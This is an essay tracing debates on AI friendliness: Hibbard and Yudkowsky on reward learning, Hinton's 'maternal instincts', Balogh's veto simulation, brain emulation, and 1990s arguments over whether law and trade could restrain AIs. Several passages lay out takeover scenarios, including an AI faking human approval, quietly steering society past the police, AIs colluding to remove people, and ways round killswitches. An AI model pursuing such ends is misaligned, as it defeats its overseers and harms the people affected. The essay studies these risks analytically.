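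He also distinguished between being able to tell two things apart and classifying them as someone wants. Suppose the trainers label three smiles as positive, and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car as negative. Later the AI meets new smiles, galaxies and smileys. It can easily tell a smiley from a smile, but neither the training labels nor the new pictures determine whether the two belong in the same class. Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize", but did not accept that the problem was hard. People agree very widely about what a human is, and he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to learn that consensus if its reward depended on agreeing with it.

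Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky had assumed an unintelligent learner and then blamed him for its failures. He had never specified a neural network, or any other algorithm. He used "reinforcement learning" to mean a problem with many possible solutions, including evolution and the scientific method. He asked Yudkowsky to show either that no reinforcement learning system could be intelligent or that every intelligent one would be unfriendly. The complaint is fair, since one bad classifier doesn't discredit all learning. But a design that is safe only with an algorithm nobody has yet is unfinished in the same way that *Creating Friendly AI* was.

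By then Hibbard had dropped the hard-wiring. In a 2004 paper he proposed two layers of learning. One set of processes would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reward would be the agreement of the humans it currently recognised. Another set would learn how to behave, and its reward would be the happiness that the first set recognised. In the notation above, the machine keeps retraining *r* while *A* grows. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He argued that the problem had moved up a level, since the AI could now build tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

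The change matters more than Yudkowsky allowed. People who see the first odd result can object to it, and their objection changes the machine's goal. This works only if they get the chance to object. A soft takeoff would leave years for corrections but a hard one might leave none, and Goertzel suggested at the time of the 2003 argument that much of the disagreement was about how fast the Singularity would go. The design is also circular, because the people whose agreement counts are those the recogniser already classifies as people. A correct start therefore tends to stay correct, but an early mistake may confirm itself. The machine could also get agreement by changing the people.

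Hibbard thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly for ever, so "more likely" was about the strongest claim anyone could make, and he said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. Part of his 2004 idea has since become routine. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate an AI's answers. Developers usually use the ratings to train a model of what people like, then use that model to train the AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has made Yudkowsky's complaint about this method. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him saying that getting an AI to give answers people like is "not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended".

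### Would a clever machine see that this was not meant?

Richard Loosemore, who had argued about AI motivation on SL4 in 2005, took Hibbard's side nearly a decade later. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) attacks scenarios in which an AI told to make people happy does something monstrous. In one, which he takes from the Singularity Institute's successor, the AI rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. He argues that we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it is incoherent to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent.

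Loosemore's main argument is that any real AI would know that its concepts are vague, its information is incomplete and its reasoning sometimes goes wrong. If its programmers told it that the jars were the result of a design error, it would have good reason to believe them. The scenario works only if the AI answers "I don't care", and Loosemore thinks it could do so only if it treated its own conclusions as infallible, which contradicts what it knows about itself. He expects such a machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

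He adds that the frightening scenarios assume a machine that reasons in explicit logical statements and maximises a single score. He prefers a machine that forms its thoughts and motives by satisfying many weak constraints at once, so that no single badly written goal can control its behaviour. By his count, about seven billion general intelligences of this kind existed in 2014, all of them human, and none of the logical kind.

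The argument about fallibility conflates two questions: whether the AI understands what its makers meant, and whether it is motivated to do it. An AI that knows it makes mistakes should doubt its beliefs, including its belief that jars will make people happy. But the disaster could happen without a false belief. The AI may know that the programmers wanted something else. Their protest is then accurate information about what they want, but it is a reason to stop only if the AI's goal refers to what they wanted. Otherwise, the AI could answer "I don't care," which would be horrible but not contradictory.

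Loosemore's seven billion examples support this reading. Humans have a sex drive because it led our ancestors to have children. People who learn this still have the same desires, and don't conclude that they have misunderstood them and must give up contraception.

His other argument, about design, is stronger. An AI whose motives took in a large amount of context, and which had to check with people before doing anything drastic, would be safer than one with a single score to maximise. Loosemore noticed that Yudkowsky had approved of code that checks the AI's goals against the programmers' intentions, but had then worried that the AI would rewire the programmers so that they approved. Loosemore asked why the AI would rewire them before checking with them. That is a reasonable question if the AI must ask first, but someone still has to design it to put asking ahead of its goal, and making it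 intelligent doesn't ensure that.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built a small simulation that separates understanding from caring. They based it on experiments with capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent has food and the other has none, and each has an energy level that is either high or low. At every step, a high level has a one in ten chance of dropping. The agent with the food can eat it to restore its own energy, or pass it to its partner to restore the partner's. The run ends early if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. The agent learns from a reward equal to the fall in its "drive", a number that measures how far it is from a good state.

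In one version the agent's drive depended only on its own energy, and it rarely shared. In another it could also see its partner's energy level, and sharing was about as rare. Yoshida and Man then changed the drive to

*D* = *D*(own) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

and the agent began feeding its partner, and both stayed well for long runs. An agent with this drive that couldn't see its partner's level passed food very often, to be on the safe side. One that could see it learned to pass food when the partner was low. So information about someone's need made the help more accurate once the agent had a stake in that need, and did nearly nothing before.

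Yoshida and Man had calculated before running any experiments that eating was always best for an agent concerned only with itself, so the result mostly follows from arithmetic. It is still useful, because Hibbard and Loosemore both expected understanding to have the effect that the second term has here. In later experiments the agent had to infer its partner's state from an outward expression, by learning which of its own expressions went with which of its own states. That brings back Hibbard's difficulty, because an agent that cares about an inferred state could, in a richer world, get the same reward by altering its partner's face, which the simulated agent couldn't do.

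### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

Hinton, the most famous supporter of building care into machines, told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that AI should have "maternal instincts". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he expects instrumental convergence to make any smart agent seek survival and control, so he thinks people can't hope to dominate machines cleverer than themselves. The only case he knew of where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby with its mother.

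Hinton doesn't make the detached lever mistake. In the interview *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he says that a baby's crying works because evolution "put a huge amount of work" into the mother. She can't bear the sound, her hormones reward her for being nice to the baby, and she really cares about the baby. People would have to do similar work on the AI. He also wants the AI to have something like an upbringing, and would keep serial killers' diaries out of its training data as he would keep them from a child learning to read.

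He expects the care to last because an AI that could rewrite its own code wouldn't want to remove it, just as most mothers would refuse to have their instincts switched off. Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2001, using Gandhi as his example, and both versions have the same limit. An AI would protect whatever it cared about, right or wrong, so one that loved smiling faces would also refuse to have that love removed.

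Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton admitted he didn't know how to build an AI with maternal instincts. Most of his critics objected to his picture of AI as a mother and people as her children. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called it the wrong way to frame the problem, and said that nobody should have to give up their dignity or their power to decide. Emmett Shear, who runs an AI alignment company, preferred collaborative relationships between people and AIs to instilling human values. In *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, a mother of two writes that the instinct comes and goes with exhaustion, and that it can turn into control when it lasts too long. She would reverse the metaphor and cast people as the parents.

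Li has a point, because a baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can get her to come, but she decides what happens next. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's observation that carers often go against what someone wants at the moment for that person's own good. This is a virtue in a parent, but a superintelligence that did the same would overrule adults, who would have to hope it was right about what was good for them.

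Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, welcomed the proposal as a simplified version of his own. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quotes his plan to hard-wire AI systems so that they can only pursue objectives people give them, within guardrails. He thinks the two most important guardrails are empathy and submission to humans. Hinton agreed about empathy but had just said that submission won't work.

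The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that a computer can have a maternal instinct. As TechCentral.ie summarises him, maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that machines lack, so they can at best simulate it, and a simulation may not hold when incentives change. The worry about incentives is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the claim about chemistry. Yoshida and Man's agent had no hormones, yet it fed its partner because its reward included the partner's condition. For a machine to be safe, its reward must actually depend on the condition of others and continue to do so.

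The older idea of bringing AIs up has also returned. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) calls for "autonomy-supporting parenting" of the most advanced systems, so that they adopt values as their own, and warns that patronising them will very likely lead to rebellion. Yudkowsky's old reply about rebellion applies to this argument, since a builder who doesn't know whether an AI has the machinery for resentment can't assume that it will rebel or that it will love people.

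### Attempts to engineer sympathy

When an interviewer asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, he answered "Not really." More work was under way than his answer suggests, but most of it was theoretical or used very small models.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is looking for the machinery that Yudkowsky said was missing. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a part that learns during life and a part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes specify what counts as rewarding. He places the drives behind compassion and friendship in the second part, along with those behind spite. If researchers could work out how these drives operate, engineers might write something similar into an AI's reward. His later essay *Social drives 1* describes one of them as a "Sympathy Reward". Its subtitle, "from compassion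 to dehumanization", reflects the fact that the human version doesn't always produce kindness. No one has built an AI from this research programme.

Other researchers study empathy in artificial agents and neural networks. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes agents that infer what others want and how much those others care about anyone else, and use this to choose what to do. The model leaves out shared feeling, so it mostly covers the part of empathy that involves understanding others. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looks for patterns in neural networks that resemble mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. Wyrick suggests that such patterns could give an AI a built-in motive to cooperate. They might, but a torturer also needs to understand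 what the victim feels, and the patterns alone don't determine how a system will use that understanding.

Balogh (2026) makes the most direct attempt at Hinton's proposal in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, arguing that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. Balogh starts with a proof that a learner doesn't pick up care by itself, so the care has to come from outside its own objective. If neither the learner's reward nor its inputs depend on what happens to other people, relabelling harmless outcomes as harmful changes nothing in its training, and it ends up behaving exactly the same way.

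In Balogh's simulated world, people called Anna and Béla get thirsty and ask for water, which the "child" network must bring within two steps. The child would get more reward from a task of its own, and sometimes the water is poisoned. During training, a "mother" network judges the child's proposed actions and stops the harmful ones, while the child learns to reproduce those judgements as a score between 0 and 1. Once the mother network is gone, the child may choose only among actions that score at least one half or, if none does, the highest-scoring one. The score also reflects later harm. If the water is poisoned and two steps are left, continuing its own task does no harm yet but leaves no time to fetch clean water, so it scores 0.2, while swapping the water scores 1.

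Balogh uses a veto because a discount on harmful actions fails when the reward is large enough. If harmful actions count for a tenth of their reward, one with a reward of 1,000 still beats a harmless one with a reward of 50. With the veto, and with the score protected from being erased by later learning, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. In a second world, where the child prepares a reply and then speaks, they said nothing harmful in 270 episodes.

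These results are real, but they come from a world with 27 kinds of situation, where Balogh could write down in advance what counts as harm. Nobody can do that in the world Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about. The veto also doesn't change what the child wants. The child would still rather get on with its task, but the veto stops it. Hinton, by contrast, hopes for a machine that could remove its care but doesn't want to. Balogh's guarantees hold while the veto and the update rule stay protected, and he has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep them.

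## Would copies of human minds be safer than designed ones?

Balogh could define harm in advance because the simulated world was tiny. Nobody would need to define it for a copied brain. If someone scanned a kind and careful nurse accurately enough, the emulation would have whatever makes her kind and careful, even if no scientist could say what that was. Lorrey relied on a similar idea in 2000, when he predicted that programmers would start from the human mind.

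This argument meets Yudkowsky's demand that every motive have a source, because scanning a brain copies its motives along with the machinery they depend on. Most objections are therefore about what human values are like and what would happen to them after the copying.

### Porting a mind without understanding it

Moravec described how a human mind might be copied in *Mind Children* (1988). *Pattern Identity*, a later text on uploading, retells the scene, in which a robot surgeon opens a patient's skull and lays a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the first few millimetres and build a three-dimensional chemical map. In the book, the surgeon then writes a program that does the same job as that layer, removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer, until the whole mind is running on a computer. Moravec offered this as a way for people to keep up with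 their robot descendants, not as a way to make the robots safe.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered what might happen if emulation arrived before AI. After nine years in AI research, he suspected that designing a mind from scratch was one of the hardest tasks people could attempt, so computers as powerful as a brain might exist long before anyone could program one to think. Neuroscientists might by then have learned how small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, change state as they interact. Engineers could then take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run models of all the units together. If each model was good enough, the emulation would respond to the world as the original brain had.

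Hanson compared copying a human mind to porting software. You can run an old game on a new computer without knowing how the game works, as long as you can imitate the machine it was written for. He still used the comparison in his book *The Age of Em* (2016).

He also thought early copies that got details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Less obvious errors could be worse for everyone else. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that capturing a person's values might take a very accurate emulation. A less accurate one could still be able to do the nurse's job but lack her conscience.

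Vinge's remarks on uploading, in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), are about feasibility. He thought uploading had a special virtue because it "sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments", presumably since brains already manage to think. But he added that in its most conservative form it would give only "weak superhumanity", a human mind that runs faster. This limit also matters for safety. A faithful copy has human values but only human abilities, so someone would have to change it to make it a superintelligence, and its origin as a copy would then no longer guarantee what it values.

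### Kurzweil's merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people and AI to merge, and thought this would keep AI's values human. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, quotes his central claim that AI will be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains" and that "it will reflect our values because it will be us." Just before this passage in his book, Kurzweil admits that there can be no absolute protection against strong AI. A little later, he recommends fostering liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now so that future machines will reflect them, but he concedes that this approach is vague and not foolproof.

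Hibbard replied, "But which of us?" He expected the wealthy and powerful to merge first. Without regulation, he thought, the gaps in intelligence between people would exceed the gap between people and their pets, while people kept all their competitive instincts. He also pointed out that nuclear weapons are built and controlled by "us", and nobody takes that as a reason to leave them unregulated.

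Kurzweil's inference that an AI embedded in us would share our values is also doubtful. A pacemaker is embedded in its owner's body but has none of her values. If an implant did nearly all of a person's thinking, its goals might matter more than hers, and those goals would still have to come from somewhere. An emulation copies the part of a person that values come from, whereas a merger may only connect an AI to that part.

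### Whom would you upload first?

On 25 March 1999 the Extropians list discussed who should be uploaded first. Den Otter wanted to make sure nobody became a superintelligence before he did. Lorrey answered that if everyone took that attitude nobody would ever upload, and that it was all a matter of trust. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't trust a human at all. He guessed, though, that a huge organisation that gained the power to upload people would pass over den Otter and choose somebody like Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer on the list whom he called altruistic and respectful of other people's goals.

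Crocker replied, in a message that Lorrey quoted, "I wouldn't trust me if I were them." He tolerated other people's goals partly because he didn't think anyone could yet prove which norms were right, so his own might be wrong. If he became a superintelligence and worked out that the world would be better with some people's atoms put to another use, he was "more committed to rationality than to humanity". He also said he was an altruist because he needed cooperation to get what he wanted, and that if he stopped needing it, his attitude would probably change.

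This is only Crocker's forecast about himself, but Yudkowsky had just picked him as a likely choice. It is also hard to see how a selection panel would do better, since a candidate who was sure of his own virtue would hardly be more reassuring.

Lorrey wanted candidates for uploading to pass tests of personal integrity and accept hard-wired restrictions like Asimov's Laws, the science-fiction rules that forbid robots to harm people. The restrictions would stay until perhaps 10,000 people had uploaded, when the others could offset the influence of any one of them. This might not work, because uploads can copy themselves, and all 10,000 could soon be copies of the person who copied fastest.

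Yudkowsky doubted that a person's integrity would survive becoming superintelligent. He thought people had evolved integrity only because they make mistakes, have different goals and can hurt one another. He said that no experience could make him use humanity for spare atoms. He had ruled it out altogether, because he would be more likely to apply any exception wrongly than rightly. But he had made that commitment because he was fallible, and he expected a superintelligent version of himself to abandon it.

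Yudkowsky preferred an AI to a copy of a human mind because an AI "does not have our evolved political emotions", an argument he later developed in *Creating Friendly AI*. He knew how the motives worked in "Elisson", the AI in his design document *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and said he would trust it over himself. He wrote that he wouldn't trust any mind unless he could see its source code.

Vinge had made a similar suggestion in 1993, when he discussed people who amplify their own intelligence. He wrote that a creature built from nothing might be much more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he repeated an argument from his friend Mike Gannis, that human brains carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" which designed machines could do without. Gannis said the only person he would trust to become a god first was himself. Vinge accepted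 the argument but not that exception.

The objection is valid, because an accurate scan of a person would also copy any cruelty, ambition and self-deception. But Yudkowsky was comparing real people with an AI that existed only as a design, and he assumed it would work as he intended. Developers have since built AI mostly by training networks of billions of numbers, which nobody can read as a programmer reads code, so they still lack much of the advantage he expected from designing it.

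Yudkowsky's case for the AI also applies only until it becomes superintelligent. Elisson's precautions were meant to lapse at that point, as he expected his own to. He told Crocker that neither of them would do anything irrevocable until they were intelligent enough to reach the same truth from any starting point. He worried that somebody might run amok at an early stage. If there is no such truth, starting values matter throughout, and a mind with neither cruelty nor sympathy isn't clearly a better starting point than Crocker's.

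### What speed and power might do

Bostrom thought it was hard to predict how even someone chosen for exceptional virtue would act in radically alien circumstances, with greater intelligence and a chance to take over the world. An emulation would at least be more likely to have humanlike motives than a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips. He added that whether this is reassuring depends on one's view of human nature.

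Hanson's figures illustrate how alien an upload's circumstances could be. He calculated that a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could hold a brain that ran about 260 times faster than ours and used 16 watts. At that speed, an upload waiting a week for an ordinary human's answer would experience the wait as five years. Hanson thought uploads might go mad in some unknown way or slowly lose the ability to learn after hundreds or thousands of years of experience.

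Nobody has any evidence of how human character holds up under such conditions. We know decent people only from lives of about a century at most, spent among others who think at the same speed and can usually answer back. An emulation wouldn't necessarily turn cruel, since plenty of people are kind to those who can't hurt them, but a person's good record is limited evidence of how their emulation would behave.

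### Copying changes which values survive

Hanson's article contains a different threat to human values, one that doesn't require anybody to be wicked. Take an upload who works as a contract lawyer and gets an offer to pay for a copy of herself. Let *w* be the wage the copy could earn, *m* the lowest income at which she thinks its life would be worth living, and *i* the payments on the loan for its hardware. She agrees as long as

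*w* > *m* + *i*

Every new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes *w* down. Suppose *w* starts at 100 and *i* is 10. A lawyer with an *m* of 60 stops making copies when the wage falls to 70. Another, with an *m* of 20, continues until it falls to 30. By then most contract lawyers are copies of her, and she has set the wage for the whole trade on her own.

Hanson expected the same process to select for values too. It would favor uploads who found life worth living even when it was hard or short, spent little on anything that didn't eventually pay for itself, and minded death less, at least when other copies lived on. If a copy failed at a risky venture and lost its hardware, they would see that as roughly like being too drunk to remember a party. Lenders would speed up this selection by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Selection that takes many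 generations in animals could happen about as fast as factories could make hardware.

This didn't alarm Hanson. He thought an upload who chose many poor copies over one rich one was like a parent who gives up leisure to have children. He expected total wealth to grow, so that ordinary people who owned a share of it could stop working and still get richer. To prevent a revolt, he relied on letting uploads live and trade in the same society as everyone else.

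Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, followed the same pressures to a darker place. Shulman, then writing for the Singularity Institute, pointed out how much an employer could gain from emulations that didn't mind being deleted:

- Save a worker at the moment of peak concentration. For each short job, start a fresh copy from that state and delete it when the job is done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold.
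- Teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.
- Put copies through staged situations to test their loyalty, then restart from the saved state before experience can change their values.

An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape such treatment, but one that cared more about its group would accept it. Groups of these more loyal emulations, which Shulman called superorganisms, would outbid the others for hardware. In one of his examples, two powers could each destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. People who cared about their own survival would regard that as a catastrophe, while a superorganism would restore its dead from stored copies and might consider the losses acceptable.

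Shulman also thought superorganisms could be useful, because copies with known and stable values could inspect one another's countries and enforce a treaty against reckless experiments, including experiments on emulations. He recommended carefully choosing, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations, so that any superorganisms would come from benevolent people.

This would be a much better version of Lorrey's integrity tests. A fresh copy doesn't remember earlier tests, so the examiners can vary a situation a million times without the candidate learning what they are looking for. But as with Molloy's plan to breed friendly machines, the result depends on what the examiners reward, and a government or company would be tempted to reward loyalty to itself.

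Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He observed that in nature and in business, the parts of winning systems share values closely on a small scale and much less on a large one. The parts of one brain have more in common than the members of a family, and a team has more in common than a nation. Copies that adapted to different jobs would grow less alike, and preventing this would take resources. Constantly resetting the copies would also erase what they had learned. He thought that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman described with fewer resources, especially since an emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed. He expected groups with shared values to be somewhat larger than today's, but far too small to span the world.

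Hanson has the stronger argument about size, but it doesn't support the claim that emulations would keep human values. He accepted that there would be some selection for people who accept such terms, and his own article had predicted that selection would be powerful. Bostrom had argued in 2004 that this kind of competition could remove much of what people value, including humour. Hanson's reading gives reason to hope that emulations would keep the peace, but it doesn't show that they would stay much like us.

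### Stopping halfway

Anna Salamon, a colleague of Shulman's, made the cautious case for emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with him, she said that emulations are "a relatively known quantity" and "have our values", and showed a picture of marching soldiers to illustrate the downside. She didn't think a world of emulations would last, because emulated researchers would design AI faster than human ones could. The benefit she saw was extra time for safety work. If a project led its rivals by four years and ran its emulations a thousand times faster than human brains, the emulations would have four thousand subjective years to do that work.

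Bostrom's complaint about this route is that it takes two dangerous steps instead of one. Let *e* be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in disaster, *b* the chance that AI does so after emulations have prepared for it, and *a* the chance that AI does so if it comes first. Emulation first is safer only if

*e* + (1 − *e*) × *b* < *a*

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 30% and that the emulations' work brings *b* down to 20%. Then *e* must be below 12.5%. Bostrom thought that emulations would probably make the later step safer, but found it very unclear whether that would make up for the risk of the earlier step.

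Editing an emulation adds another danger. Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code" and warned that brains can quickly become inhuman once you start changing them. An emulation that made itself smarter would be changing a program that nobody wrote or fully understands.

Research might also never produce an emulation. Emulation needs faster computers, better brain scans and better models of neurons, and Salamon noted that all of these also help people build brain-like AI. Bostrom called such AI neuromorphic, meaning that it borrows some of the brain's organisation without accurately copying any particular brain. He thought it might be the least safe kind of AI, because engineers could get it to work by imitation without understanding it, and it wouldn't have human motives by default.

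Given Byrnes's division of the brain, an engineer who wants a good learner has every reason to copy the parts that learn and leave out the ones behind compassion. But the safety argument depends most on copying the motivations that such an engineer might leave out. In a conversation from Mark O'Connell's *To Be a Machine*, excerpted in the book index *brain emulation*, Sandberg complains that Kurzweil's picture of emulation omits this "subcortical mess of motivations".

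### How far emulation has got

Shulman, citing a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, thought emulation might be feasible by the middle of this century. Experts disagreed about whether it was a likely route to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, reports a survey in which 46% of participants at a conference on general AI named emulation as a promising approach, while none of the respondents from the hundred most-cited AI authors did.

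The leading emulation in 2026 is of a fruit fly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a demonstration that the San Francisco company Eon Systems made public in March. The model has 139,255 neurons and about fifty million synapses, wired according to a map of a real fly's brain. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The model controls a virtual body, which walks, turns and grooms its antennae. The model can't form memories, because experience doesn't change the connections between its neurons.

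The largest nervous systems anyone has mapped completely also seem to belong to flies. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents a map of the whole male fruit fly brain, and according to Nexithon Technologies, the male's central nervous system has about 166,700 neurons. A human brain has around 85 billion, roughly half a million times as many. If each human neuron has a thousand connections, the brain has 85 trillion connections, compared with fifty million in the simulated fly.

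A bigger map of a brain wouldn't settle whether a copy was faithful. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues connected the wiring diagram of a nematode worm to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. A worm has no legs, and its brain holds no information about how to use them, but the simulated fly walked like a real one because the training supplied what was missing.

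An emulation's values would be hard to check by watching what it does. Suppose that engineers scanned Crocker, filled the gaps in their model by training it to act like him, and found that it talked and voted as he did. They still couldn't tell whether they had copied his motives or trained a system with different motives to imitate him. Hanson's plan would avoid this problem only if the models of the small units were accurate before anyone adjusted the whole to match the person.

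Work on human brains is at a much earlier stage. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide the field into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect and simulating the result. Emulating a human brain would require all three, at a far larger scale than emulating a fly's.

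Trained AI systems already do much skilled human work, so uploads now look unlikely to come first, as Hanson's title supposed they might. That doesn't refute his reasoning about what would follow if they did, but it removes most of the argument's practical value for making the first superintelligence safe. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, still presents emulation as a possible help in aligning AI, but calls it a theoretical construct with no agreed path and uncertain funding and timelines.

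AI might enormously speed up the work of copying human minds. Salamon mentioned the possibility of using a partly controlled AI to produce emulations, which would help build a more advanced AI. But people would have to trust the AI that did the copying, and check its work, before they had any emulations to help them.

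## Would trade and law keep AIs peaceful?

Hanson expected property and trade, rather than kindness, to keep emulations from revolting. In August 1996, two years after his article on them, he argued on the Extropians list that the same institutions would keep the peace with AIs, whether or not their minds were like ours.

### The 1996 exchange

Sandberg was answering More, who wanted AI's makers to think about its values because AIs in the computer networks could extort a great deal from people. More thought AI would probably arrive before really good robots, so AIs might still need people for physical work for a while, which would leave people in a strong position. Sandberg doubted that AIs would resort to extortion, since any superintelligence could work out that humans react irrationally to it.

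Hanson replied that More gave too much credit to values and too little to social institutions. He argued that the United States is not usually at war with Mexico, and tall people haven't slaughtered short people, for reasons that have little to do with how much one group values or likes the other. Armies deter nations, laws deter criminals, and people need one another. Hanson concluded that we had little to fear from AIs that were free, owned property, and had nations and companies as allies. He did expect people to have reason to fear AIs that could do their jobs better for less money.

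Bostrom asked Hanson whether he meant that society shapes what powerful agents value. Hanson said no, he meant that legal and military deterrence prevents violence among agents with very different values. Bostrom then asked whether a somewhat malicious AI would leave people alone because harming them was illegal and the police would come for it. Hanson agreed. He said that in the worst case people would hunt the AI down and kill it, and that if this didn't deter it enough, they might kill its kin too, which he called "an ancient idea".

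This argument rests on much weaker assumptions about AI than the arguments from inheritance or upbringing do. Even a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to avoid being destroyed, and to protect its copies if they share that goal. So Hanson was right that deterrence doesn't require human values, but it does require someone who can carry out the threat. His own example shows what happens when nobody can. In 1848, after winning a war, the United States took about half of Mexico's territory. The later peace didn't depend on Americans becoming fonder of Mexicans, but no institution had protected Mexico when its neighbour wanted the land and was strong enough to take it.

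Bostrom's next post was about an AI too strong for the police. He granted that people would switch off a laboratory machine that was only somewhat cleverer than a brilliant human. If such a machine ran a banking system, it might do great economic damage, but it was unlikely to destroy everything. A machine a million times faster than a human brain could steer a whole society with suggestions that each seemed reasonable, and it would appear so decent that the police wouldn't notice a crime. How well this worked would depend on how much psychology and sociology was left for it to discover. If society was already close to disaster, the machine might not have to push very hard. Bostrom mentioned a deadly virus created as a by-product of a medical experiment, and a small incident that turned China and the United States against each other.

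Hanson conceded that if there were one mean superintelligence and the rest of the world was far behind, we would be at its mercy, as we would be if one person controlled any vastly superior technology. But he thought no AI would be very far ahead of the others, "so they can police each other". Forste argued that a superintelligence's other projects would restrain it. Clemmensen thought Bostrom's estimate of decades was far too long, and wrote that an AI that kept improving itself would be able to destroy humanity within weeks.

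The next day Bostrom gave two reasons to doubt that AIs would police one another. The first, which came from Clemmensen, was that an AI might find a radical improvement to its own design, or be the first to make good use of nanotechnology, and win before anyone else knew there was a contest. The second, which applied even if progress was slow, was that later AIs would be built with the first one's discoveries, so they would in effect be its offspring and might inherit its values. If a bad group of people had built the first AI, its success would make the group more powerful, and the group's values would probably go into later machines too. The AIs could then form a "tacit consensus" about getting rid of people, even if none of them was far ahead.

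This second objection is harder for Hanson to answer because it applies in the world he expected. If every police force bought its AI from the same company, a flaw in one would probably be a flaw in all of them. Agents with the same values don't always cooperate, however. Two thieves may both value money and still inform on each other, because each wants it for himself. Two machines that both want as many paperclips as possible to exist have much less to quarrel about. Hanson's AI police would therefore work best if AIs were selfish, as evolved creatures tend to be, but Yudkowsky later argued that designed minds needn't be.

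In late September, Clemmensen and Hanson were still arguing about how fast a superintelligence could improve itself. Clemmensen thought people couldn't do much to improve their own minds because they didn't understand the basics of human cognition. They did understand computers, so a superintelligence that was partly a computer could keep building better hardware and software for itself. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that firms would pay a higher premium for clever researchers if progress depended heavily on cleverness. On this view, there were plenty of good ideas, and the big expense was the dull work of trying them out. The size of the world market determined how much of that work got done, so even a brilliant machine would need the rest of the economy to improve.

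### What could people sell to a superintelligence?

Two years later, More's argument was much closer to Hanson's. In the 1998 debate on Vinge's Singularity, he wrote that even if he became a superintelligence, he couldn't change the world single-handedly, because he would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. A superintelligence would mostly have to work at the pace of those slower organisations, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He made an exception for the case where advanced nanotechnology and robotics came before superintelligence, so his reassurance still depended on the condition he had set in 1996, that the machine can't yet do physical work without us.

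Yudkowsky expected that condition to fail quickly. In June 1999 he wrote that any research lab in a free society with nanotechnology could make either a devastating weapon or a computer far beyond human ability, and that such a society "would not last long enough for legal issues to become relevant".

In September 2000, Lorrey predicted that a superintelligence would learn market principles and help people in return for processing power. Yudkowsky called the idea "seriously over-anthropomorphic". This was too harsh, because an AI doesn't need human feelings to want processing power or to notice that people will trade it for help. Lorrey's mistake was to assume that the AI would always have to ask people for processing power. He had an answer to this too. He thought that a killswitch needs little intelligence to operate, and that people could keep the AI on a network physically separate from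 the internet. The AI would have to trade for processing power as long as those precautions worked.

Later that month Molloy suggested that people keep AIs happy so that the AIs would love them. Leitl replied, in a message that Atkins quoted, that this would work only while the AIs were on an equal footing with humans. Once they began to improve themselves, they would leave humans behind. "You can't reciprocate to a god in any meaningful way", he wrote, and he asked why a god should see humans as more than a feature of the landscape. On 2 October Leitl wrote that the AI could get no benefit from a transaction with humans, "apart from eating you", since it had a good use for all the atoms in their bodies.

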